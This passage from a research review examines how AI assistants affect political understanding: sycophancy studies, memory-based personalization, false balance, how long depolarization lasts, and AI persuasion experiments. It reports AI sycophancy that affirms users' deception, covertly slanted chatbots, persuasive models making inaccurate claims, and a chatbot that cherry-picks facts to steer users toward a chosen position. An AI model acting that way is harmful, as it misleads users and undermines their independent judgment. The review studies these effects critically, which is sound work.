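The contrast probably overstates the problem for ordinary users. The newspaper presumably invited its contributors partly because they would say different things, and the models were writing opinion essays, not explaining a dispute. The common arguments may be enough for a user who wants to know why most opponents disagree. But she misses the variety in opponents' reasons, including the narrower, more concrete ones that might not fit her picture of the other side. Asking a second assistant won't help much if it gives the same argument.

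In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose replacing an assistant's single voice with several side by side. Their mock-up has a skeptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher, and the user can change how many voices there are and how much they differ. They argue that users have little reason to question one polished answer because it looks finished, and that showing several competing answers forces them to compare.

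Nobody has yet shown that this design helps people understand their opponents. The paper reviews other research and doesn't test the design. It also describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents changed people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. A lopsided panel could therefore sway users more than a single lopsided answer. Agents representing real political groups would be more relevant to political disputes than a skeptic and an optimist, but language models tend to exaggerate those groups' views.

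### How do a user's own views change the answer?

An assistant may answer less fairly when it knows who is asking. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with mirrored prompts. One prompt might say "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified" and another "totally unjustified," each followed by a yes-or-no question. If the stated belief made no difference, a model's answers should agree with the user about half the time across the set.

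The researchers found that models systematically shifted toward the prompt's framing, even on factual topics such as physics and biology. Half of their prompts told the model to support or challenge the user's belief, and following an instruction isn't bias. In the other half, the user only mentioned a belief, which is closer to ordinary use. But most real users don't demand a yes or no, and a longer answer leaves more room for the other side.

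Evidence from longer answers supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' open-ended answers with the range of claims people made in real discussions. The models covered less of that range once they knew what the user believed. A user who says "I'm for gun control, so why would anyone oppose it?" may therefore get a less complete answer than one who asks about both sides without stating a view.

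Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, so users' views could affect the answers they get even if they don't mention those views in the current one. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a study of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, recruited just before the 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent political questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much the answers varied by chance. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans) without being told whether memory was on.

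With memory on, answers shifted slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average answer with memory would lean further toward the user's party than about 54 percent of answers without it. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized.

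Emphasis is hard for a user to notice. Suppose two neighbors ask an assistant how tariffs have affected the country. One answer might start with factory jobs and the other with grocery prices, and both could be accurate. But each neighbor would learn more about the concerns they already had, and neither would see the other's answer.

The results are preliminary, and people willing to install the extension may not be typical users. The audit could also understate personalization. Even with memory off, models often have access to a user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison answers may have been somewhat personalized too.

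### What does an agreeable assistant do to its users?

Sycophancy matters more if it changes what people think. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested whether it does in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Depending on the condition, the researchers told the bot to validate the user's view, told it to challenge that view, or gave it no instructions. A control group talked to a bot about cats and dogs.

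Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic bot made people's positions about 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by about 4. The disagreeable bot made positions about 2.3 points less extreme than in the control group. The bot without instructions did not make positions significantly more extreme.

These figures come from the first version of the paper. The benefit of the disagreeable bot is less certain than the harm of the sycophantic one. A later summary, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), says only that explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable models "sometimes" shifted attitudes in these experiments, and that standard models had no effect. Still, a small softening from the disagreeable bot would fit Hruschka and Appel's experiments, in which counterarguments made positions less extreme.

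The third experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) is the most informative for designers because it tested the effects of validation and facts separately. It had 1,183 participants and used three newer models. When the bots gave facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme positions than people who talked to the disagreeable one. When the bots only validated or disagreed, there was no such difference. One-sided facts therefore seem to make positions more extreme, while praise mostly makes the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant could be friendly and still be fair if it included the other side's facts.

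When an assistant agrees with a user about a personal dispute, the user can lose sight of the other person's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal behavior. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. The drop was as much as 28 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Making the tone more machine-like or telling people that the reply came from an AI made no difference.

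One explanation, from Iyer's account of an earlier version, is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view. The experiments didn't involve political opponents, but users need to hear the other side's reasons whether they ask about a dispute with a colleague or one between political parties.

Conlon and Schwardmann report a more reassuring result. They gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investments, sharing money with a stranger and support for public policies. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an ordinary chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together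 than those who had no chat. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite.

The most likely reason is that even a slanted answer contained some information people had not considered. People's views moved closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more objective facts. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the effect shrank, but people's views still didn't move further apart than those of people who hadn't used it.

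This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary sycophancy inevitably drives people to extremes. But most of the decisions weren't partisan, and people have fewer reasons to resist advice about an investment than about abortion. The experiment measured choices, so it also doesn't show whether people could explain why someone else would choose differently.

### Will users choose a fairer assistant?

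Users are poor judges of whether an assistant treats the other side fairly. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and they consistently preferred the sycophantic ones. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the agreeable models higher in quality, trusted them more, were more likely to return to them, and often described them as fair and honest.

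This creates a commercial problem, because a company that asks users whether its assistant is biased will get the most favorable answers about an assistant that agrees with everyone. If it also trains on users' ratings, it will reward agreement. The Associated Press (2026) cites research by Anthropic suggesting that assistants are sycophantic partly because of human preferences. It adds that in December 2025 Anthropic described its latest models as "the least sycophantic of any to date."

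People seem to want only so much agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic version of their chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also sent standard questions to 102 other models and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing. These findings are compatible with those of Rathje and colleagues, who compared sycophantic bots with openly disagreeable ones, if today's assistants are already about as agreeable as most people like.

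Assistants can also present both sides instead of agreeing or disagreeing with users. The balanced answers that Stray and colleagues tested lost less than 10 percent of the approval that one-sided answers received, and 4 percent of their ratings were strongly negative, compared with 7 percent for the models' ordinary answers. A company's assistant could probably give both sides on most issues without losing much approval. The loss would be greatest on issues such as abortion, where many users object to seeing the other side at all.

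### When does balance become false balance?

All three measures of fairness could reward false balance, which means presenting a settled factual question as an open dispute between equal sides. One settled question is whether humans are the main cause of recent global warming. An assistant that argued yes and no with equal conviction would score well on a paired-prompt test, and an answer that avoided the evidence to keep doubters happy could get a high approval score.

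Coverage has the same problem because of how researchers define a reasonable view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Under the second condition, a false belief qualifies if it is popular enough.

Researchers have mostly avoided factual disputes by asking about values. Stray and colleagues asked about policies such as carbon taxes and left out questions such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect that requiring approval from both sides would also encourage accuracy, because each side would object to the other's falsehoods, but they haven't tested this on factual questions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking that views are valid as well as counting them, and notes that the result depends on who does the checking.

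Political questions usually combine facts and values, so an assistant has to separate them. The table shows this separation for an argument about climate policy.

| Part of the dispute | Example | A fair answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Are humans the main cause of recent warming? | Says yes, gives the evidence and explains why some people doubt it |
| Open factual question | How much would a carbon tax slow the economy? | Gives the range of serious estimates and why they differ |
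| Value | How much should people pay now to protect later generations? | Gives each side's reasons without picking a winner |

An assistant can accurately explain an opposing view that rests on a false belief, because it can be true that people hold that belief. If a user asks why some parents refuse vaccines, the assistant can say that some fear autism, that large studies have found no link, and that others distrust drug companies or resent being told what to do. The answer should mention the fear of autism because omitting it would misrepresent the parents, and it should include the studies so that the user isn't misled about vaccines.

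Balance is hard to judge when people disagree about whether a question is settled. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, writing that "there are not two sides of this coin." Whether public money should pay for private schools is largely a question of values, so the answer was probably right to include both sides. Another participant thought Claude was biased for calling a view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend." Developers can't use complaints like these to identify false balance, because people make them about values as well as facts. The first step has to be working out which part of a dispute the evidence can settle. The assistant should then give the same verdict on that part whichever side the user is on.

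## How long do the effects last?

Most of the warmth people gain toward their opponents from a short exercise or conversation fades within two weeks. Changes in factual belief can last for months. Understanding what opponents think is closer to a belief than to a feeling, so it may last longer than warmth, but almost no one has measured whether it does.

### How quickly does warmth fade?

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled results from 25 published studies of 77 treatments meant to make Americans less hostile to the other party. The treatments included corrected statistics, conversations with opponents and calls for civility from party leaders. On average, they reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale.

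Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* reports that three-quarters of this gain disappeared after a week and nearly all of it within two. At that rate, the 5.4-point gain halves every three and a half days, leaving about 1.4 points after a week and 0.3 after two. If the full gain lasted, it would reverse most of the 7 percent rise in hostility between the 2016 and 2020 elections.

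The researchers then ran two experiments to see whether more treatment would help. In one, with 3,500 people, they gave several treatments in one sitting. In the other, with more than 5,000, they repeated treatments over time. Neither approach made the effect substantially larger or longer-lasting.

An average over 77 treatments can hide a few effective ones. To find the most effective treatments, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 25 in a single study of 32,059 American partisans, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They chose the 25 from 252 ideas that researchers and campaigners had submitted. They measured hostility by combining a feeling thermometer with a task in which people could share 50 cents with a stranger from the other party.

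Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced hostility, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5.0 points. The most effective was a video of British people bonding in pairs despite their political disagreements, which reduced hostility by 10.5 points. A chatbot reduced it by only 3.3 points. It asked people to guess where Democrats and Republicans stood on various issues, then told them how far apart the parties really were. This was closer to a quiz than to a conversation with a modern assistant, so it is weak evidence of what an assistant could do.

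Treatments that explained why opponents hold their views did even worse. Reading that opponents' views come from personal experiences of suffering reduced hostility by 2.1 points, and imagining what one would believe if born into different circumstances reduced it by 1.8 points. These treatments may still have taught people something, but none of the study's eight outcomes measured knowledge of what the other side thinks.

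About two weeks later, the researchers surveyed 8,644 people about ten of the treatments, including the seven that had reduced hostility most. Six still had a significant effect, and about 32 percent of the original reduction remained, more than would be expected from the meta-analysis. This is probably because the follow-up concentrated on the strongest treatments. The chatbot was probably not among them. If it had kept the same share of its effect, about one point would have remained.

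### What remained in each study?

The table lists follow-up results from the human and AI studies described so far. The warmth column includes related measures such as prejudice, and a dash marks an outcome with no reported follow-up result.

| Study | Length | Interval | Understanding | Warmth | Issue attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room | Long weekend | 10 months | – | Mostly gone | Mostly gone |
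| Perfect-day video call (Santoro and Broockman) | 12 minutes | 3 months | – | None detected | – |
| Election chat (Rossiter and Carlson) | 8 minutes | 3 days | – | 4.5 of 6.2 points | – |
| Video call about policy facts (Braghieri and colleagues) | One call | 3 months | – | Affective polarization still lower | – |
| Video call in Brazil (Blattner and Rasocha) | 30 minutes or more | 3 months | – | Affective polarization still lower, but by less | – |
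| Canvass about immigrants (Kalla and Broockman) | 11 minutes | 3–6 months | – | Prejudice: d = 0.05, not significant | d = 0.08 |
| Writing the other side's case (Gamba and colleagues) | One exercise | About 2 weeks | – | Gone | Still shifted |
| AI rewording of messages (Argyle and colleagues) | One chat | Nearly 3 months | – | Respect for opponents' views: none detected | No effect at any point |
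| AI canvass about immigrants | One chat | 5 weeks | – | Prejudice: 2.6 points lower | – |
| Republican bot (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | 5 minutes | 1 week | – | 1 of 10 points, not significant | – |
| Partisan bots (Kim and colleagues) | Up to 4 exchanges | 4 weeks or more | Perceived distance from opponents: none detected | None detected | No effect at any point |
| Two arguments with a bot (Zhu and colleagues) | Two sessions | 2 weeks between sessions | Self-rated empathy: no net change | – | – |

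Only two of the 12 rows have an entry for understanding, and neither entry comes from a test of accuracy.

Longer treatments did not reliably have longer-lasting effects. The effects of America in One Room, a weekend of deliberation, had mostly worn off after ten months, while an 11-minute canvass still had a small effect on policy views after about four and a half months. Changes in issue attitudes outlasted changes in warmth in the canvass and the writing exercise, but not in America in One Room. The follow-up intervals and measures differ too much to firmly rank the treatments by how long their effects last.

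### Why do feelings fade?

The simplest explanation for why the effects fade is that people go back to the same news and friends. A Democrat who enjoys talking to a Republican bot on Monday may have heard a dozen complaints about Republicans by Friday. Westwood, one of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, told Dartmouth that individual treatments have to compete with political and media systems that reward outrage. If he is right, warmth toward the other party should last longer among people who follow little political news, which researchers could check.

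Some participants may report more warmth than they feel to please the researchers (a demand effect). Someone who rates Republicans 10 points higher to be polite has no reason to do so a week later, so the effect would seem to fade. But demand effects can't easily explain all of the increase in warmth, because some treatments also changed behavior. In the megastudy, treatments that raised thermometer ratings more also tended to make people share more money with an opponent (a correlation of 0.83).

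A third explanation is that a treatment makes some considerations temporarily easier for people to recall without changing their underlying dispositions, as *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (Keskintürk, 2025) argues. For example, someone who has just watched a video about a likable Republican will probably think of him when she rates Republicans, but a week later she will think of someone else.

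This would also explain why the boosters had disappointing results. Each dose would remind people of the likable Republican, but the effects would not accumulate. The result would be the same if the news erased each dose's effect before the next dose, so the booster experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What might make an effect last?

Effortful thought is one possible explanation. It would fit the lasting shift in positions after the writing exercise, but not the results of America in One Room, since a deliberative poll requires more thought than anything else in the table.

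There is better evidence that personal stories have lasting effects. In the experiment with professional canvassers on video calls, a story about an immigrant changed attitudes for at least five weeks, and the AI canvass also had a detectable effect five weeks later. A story is easy to remember and doesn't depend on the listener's opinion of the storyteller. However, both experiments concerned immigrants rather than political opponents. In everyday life, people may hear more that contradicts a story about a reasonable Republican than one about an immigrant family.

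Factual correction is the third candidate, and the strongest evidence for it comes from outside research on political opponents.

### The conspiracy-belief dialogues

In a 2024 study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with an AI that argued against it using evidence. Their belief fell sharply and was still lower two months later. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports the immediate effects as d = 0.79 and 1.15, much larger than almost any others in this field.

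The researchers then ran two new experiments with 2,193 people who believed a conspiracy theory to find out why the conversations worked. Participants wrote down the theory and their reasons, an AI condensed this into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect changed little when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, called the conversation a debate, or halved the length of the AI's replies. A single tailored message also worked, without any dialogue. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments.

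Larger changes in belief were also associated with factual argument, rather than with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. In canvassing about immigrants, by contrast, stories mattered and arguments alone had no detectable effect. Evidence can answer the claim that the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave, but dislike of immigrants may not rest on a claim of that kind. These experiments measured belief straight after the conversation, so they show why the effect is large but not why it lasts.

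Later work on newer conspiracy theories is less clear about lasting effects. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested AI dialogues just after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation of about seven minutes reduced belief by around 7 points out of 100 in both cases (d = 0.38 and 0.37). It also reduced belief by about 6 points more than a list of facts did.

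In the follow-ups, the researchers asked about different events, so they tested whether skepticism had spread to other conspiracy theories rather than whether the original belief had stayed lower. Two months after the first Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunking AI were less likely to think that the truth about a second assassination attempt would be hidden. But a month after the Kirk experiment, there was no difference in suspicions about a mass shooting at a church. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

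Costello and colleagues also compared people whose belief had changed by different amounts. About 12 percent of a person's initial change was still visible in beliefs about the church shooting, and 19 percent in beliefs about other conspiracy theories. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because people who changed more might have differed in other ways.

An assistant that explains opposing views also corrects factual beliefs about the people who hold them. Learning that most Republicans care about the environmental effects of what they buy is more like correcting a factual mistake than like warming to Republicans, so the effect might last. But Dias and colleagues found that people's estimates of the other party's views vary widely from one survey to the next. The daily news also gives people new reasons to revise those estimates. A follow-up that asked people to estimate the other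 party's views again would settle whether the effect lasts, and it would cost little more than the follow-ups on warmth that researchers already run.

### Why small remainders are hard to detect

"None detected" in the table doesn't mean that nothing remained. Detecting a small effect takes far more people than most of these studies had.

Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the effect is real. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of d is about √(2/n). Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

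n ≈ 15.7 / d²

A study needs about 74 people per group to detect an effect of d = 0.46, the immediate effect of the Republican bot on warmth. Detecting an effect about a quarter as large (d = 0.12) requires about 1,090 people per group, and detecting d = 0.05 requires 6,280.

Santoro and Broockman's first experiment had 478 people, or about 239 per group, and found an immediate effect of 0.34 standard deviations. If a third of that effect had lasted three months, the researchers would have needed about 1,200 people per group to detect it reliably. They would probably have missed it even if every participant had returned.

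Adjusting for each person's starting score reduces the number of participants needed. If the starting and later scores have a correlation of 0.8, the number falls by 64 percent, from 1,090 per group to about 390. Even with such an adjustment, the one-week estimate for the Republican bot was compatible with anything from slightly less warmth to 2.5 points more, which is a quarter of the immediate gain.

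Lira Luttges and colleagues therefore combined this follow-up with one from their earlier three-group experiment, for a total of 1,467 people. The remaining effect was d = 0.12 and statistically significant. It was larger among the more extreme half of partisans (d = 0.26), the people it is most important to reach. However, the researchers hadn't planned the combined analysis, and their planned test in the newer study found no clear difference between more and less extreme partisans.

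### Would daily use change the picture?

Nearly all these studies tested a single conversation, but people use assistants every day. Whether this difference matters depends on how much of one conversation's effect lasts until the next.

If each conversation made someone 5.4 points warmer and a quarter of that gain remained after a week, as in the meta-analysis, the total gain from weekly conversations would level off at 7.2 points. At that level, 1.8 points would remain after a week, and the next conversation would add back the 5.4 that had faded. With daily conversations, about 82 percent of the gain would remain by the next one, and the total would level off at about 30 points.

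The 30-point figure is almost certainly too high. It would be right only if the hundredth conversation worked as well as the first, and the stacking experiment suggests that it wouldn't. But the booster experiment is weaker evidence against daily use than it seems. If doses are a week apart, then even if their effects add up fully, the total is only 1.8 points larger than the effect of a single dose. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that difference is d = 0.09, and detecting it would take more than 1,900 people per group.

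*Dynamic Persuasion*, which reports three studies of partisan media, found that a short article or video could persuade people for up to a week. It also raises the problem of how much statistical power studies need to detect accumulating effects. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people for up to ten weeks after they saw either one or three messages about climate change. Repetition made the effect more durable, but only in the short term.

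The closest evidence on AI is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which people argued with a chatbot twice, two weeks apart. Those who defended their own views rated themselves slightly more empathetic after the first session (0.21 standard deviations of individual changes), but the second session added nothing. Daily use would involve far more than two sessions, and each session covered a different topic. Lira Luttges and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

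Unlike a booster shot, an assistant can respond while the user is reading the news. If warmth and understanding fade because people go back to one-sided sources, explaining the other side's reasons alongside today's story might work better than a general lesson two weeks earlier. More contact with the other side doesn't always help, though. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found that such news made people colder toward those who disagreed with them about immigration, although it did not make them more negative toward the opposing party.

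A trial of daily use should also test people after they lose access to the assistant. People who can ask for the other side's reasons at any time have little need to remember them, so they might explain opposing views well with the assistant open but poorly without it.

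## When does explaining the other side become steering the user?

Explaining the other side becomes steering when the assistant, or whoever controls it, has already chosen the opinion the user should end up with. An assistant that people consult every day about politics could influence their opinions as well as their knowledge. Experiments show that an AI can shift political opinions in one conversation, mostly by supplying facts, even when people know it is trying to persuade them. But a fair assistant will change some minds too, because people who learn why their opponents disagree sometimes come to agree with them.

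### Informing, persuading and manipulating

An assistant informs people when it gives them accurate, relevant information without aiming at a particular conclusion, and persuades them when it gives reasons in order to bring them to one. Suppose a user who opposes nuclear power asks why anyone supports it. The assistant informs her if it reports supporters' main reasons, and persuades her if it selects and arranges those reasons to change her mind, though it could use many of the same true sentences in both cases.

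Steering includes open persuasion, so it isn't always manipulative. Few people would object to being steered by a campaign's chatbot that says which side it is on and argues honestly. The user in the example has more reason to object, because she asked for an explanation and got an attempt to persuade her.

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which explain manipulation as trickery, pressure or bypassing reason. The table applies these to the nuclear power example and adds a newer account from the philosopher Michael Klenk, based on carelessness.

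| Account | Influence is manipulative if it... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | avoids the person's conscious reasoning, for instance by staying hidden | Whenever energy comes up, the assistant quietly puts nuclear power first |
| Trickery | produces a false belief, misplaced attention or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation | It describes a coal mine disaster so vividly that she forgets about nuclear waste |
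| Pressure | makes it unpleasant to refuse, without forcing anyone | It keeps asking why she still hasn't reconsidered |
| Carelessness | aims at an effect without regard for whether it shows the person good reasons | Its developer trains it to use whatever wording changes the most minds |

None of the first three accounts covers every case. Nagging, for example, is neither hidden nor deceptive, and hidden influence puts no pressure on anyone. Some philosophers have concluded that manipulation has no single definition.

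The carelessness account is useful for AI because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. It is unclear whether a language model has intentions, but a developer can fail to check how its model changes people's minds.

Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong. It can harm people, weaken their control over their own decisions, or treat them as devices to operate, using reasons as what the philosopher Claudia Mills calls "causal levers." Few philosophers think it is always wrong. An interrogator could probably justify manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, but many would say that even then an honest method would be better if one were available. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that manipulates people for a good cause, such as reducing hostility.

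### How far can an AI move people?

In the largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to persuade people of a given position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

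Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The table shows how much other changes added to persuasiveness.

| Change | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (two open models) | 2.3 |
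| Using a model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The second method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which made the model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without relying on a major developer. Personalization had the smallest effect, though it is what many people fear most.

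Telling models to use deep canvassing made them less persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, perhaps because most of the issues discussed were ordinary policy questions rather than matters of prejudice.

Persuasive models were also less accurate. Across the study, an AI fact-checker rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of the claims in those conversations would be inaccurate.

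The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, since telling one model to make up information increased its errors but didn't make it more persuasive. More likely, the false claims appeared because a model that has to produce 20 or more claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones. An honest assistant could therefore still be highly persuasive.

Part of the effect also lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people's opinions still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original shift.

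In experiments published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate during election campaigns in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The effect was larger in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

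The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

These experiments paid people to discuss politics with a machine, which most people rarely do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion about universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) over a longer period. After eight weeks, the estimated shift in support was only 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range was from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. In a separate experiment, a single open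 conversation about basic income shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

This is reassuring about assistants that people mostly use for recipes and spreadsheets, but less so about an assistant that explains opposing views. Its users come to discuss politics and are ready to hear arguments, so their conversations would be more like the single open conversation.

Conversations with AI may also change people's actions as well as their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of these conversations on political behavior.

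### Slanted chatbots that nobody announced

A slanted assistant can influence people without obviously arguing for anything. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to leave than a standard marriage. They then played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and discussed their plan with the chatbot.

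In the budget task, participants moved toward the chatbot's side even when it wasn't their own. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different things. The conservative chatbot, for instance, talked more about safety, and the liberal one more about fairness. Users could easily mistake this slant for an explanation of what matters in a budget.

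Just over half of the people who used a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, but it appeared to influence them as much as it influenced those who didn't. Knowing about AI may have helped slightly. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected on the conservative topics, but there was little sign of this elsewhere. Both findings are correlational and come from small groups, so they are weak evidence about whether teaching people about AI would protect them.

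Even the neutral chatbot made both Democrats and Republicans more supportive of policies that liberals usually support, so much so that the liberal chatbot had no additional effect. This could reflect a hidden slant in the neutral chatbot or what people concluded once they knew what the policies were, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### A chatbot that moves people to the middle

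The hardest case is a chatbot that steers people toward moderation. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans what the next administration should do about aid to Ukraine. Answers ran from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded people who chose the middle answer, 4, which was to keep support at its current level. The rest talked to a GPT-4o chatbot for up to six minutes.

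Half of the participants used a chatbot instructed to move them to 4, the middle of the scale. Afterward, 33 percent of them had moved closer to the middle, compared with 9 percent of the control group. On average, the chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control chatbot did (d of about 0.42). The effect was still significant a month later, in a survey disguised as an unrelated study.

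People who talked to the depolarizing chatbot also said they could better understand someone with an entirely different opinion. They felt no warmer toward such people and were no more likely to think those people shared their moral values.

The gain in understanding is less convincing than it looks, because participants rated their own understanding and the comparison of ratings after the chat didn't account for a difference of about 2.5 points between the groups beforehand. A bigger problem is that the control chatbot, which Walter calls neutral, was instructed to validate people's opinions, make them more confident and avoid anything that might cause doubt. It may have made people less able to understand their opponents, which would make the other chatbot look better.

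A second experiment with a different topic and design found no such gain. Participants talked about immigration with the AI, talked about it with a person who would earn a dollar for moving them toward the middle, or read a list of arguments. Each group had about 280 people. Those who talked to the AI or read the list moved significantly toward the middle. Reported understanding of opponents fell in all three groups, and the drop was significant among those who talked to a person or read the list. The paid persuaders' own reported understanding also fell, by 6 points.

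People can become more moderate without feeling that they understand their opponents better. Designers who count moderation as success could miss that people understand their opponents less.

### Both sides of the aid bill

The chatbot's instructions show how it can steer people with facts. Walter checked every argument and gave the chatbot separate lists of arguments for people on each side. The table compares some of these arguments.

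| Subject | For people who wanted less aid | For people who wanted more aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Aid is small, about 0.35 percent of a year's GDP | Aid is large, about $175 billion |
| Money for needs at home | A lack of political will is the obstacle, not aid | Some of the aid could have paid for roads and schools |
| Risk | Withdrawing support could encourage Russia to attack again | Increasing support could draw NATO into a wider war |

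All of these could appear in a fair account of the dispute, but each user heard mainly the points in the column that would move them to 4. Users who wanted more aid heard that it was expensive, while those who wanted less heard that it was cheap. If they had compared what they heard, both groups would probably have felt misled.

The chatbot had instructions to say openly that it thought the moderate position was best, so it might not count as manipulative on some versions of the hidden-influence account. It is more clearly a problem on the trickery account, because it drew people's attention to whichever considerations suited its goal. It also had instructions to end the conversation only once it knew the person was convinced, which comes close to pressure.

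### Is moderation a neutral goal?

There is a reasonable case for chatbots like this one. Extreme division can make compromise impossible, and other campaigners already try to push people apart. Aiming for the middle also treats both sides alike. Walter argues that the center of the scale is a natural reference point because people broadly agree that less polarization would be good but disagree about where everyone should end up. The center was also the most popular answer, though he then excluded the people who chose it.

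The main objection is that the center depends on who writes the scale. "Keep the current level of support" would have been at one extreme if the scale had run from keeping current aid to sending American troops. The same words would also have described a different policy a year earlier. The policy helped some people and hurt others, and a chatbot that moves people toward existing policy favors those who are content with it.

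In the United States in 1960, the midpoint between racial segregation and equal rights would have been some segregation. An assistant that moved everyone to that midpoint would have reduced polarization but made many people's opinions worse.

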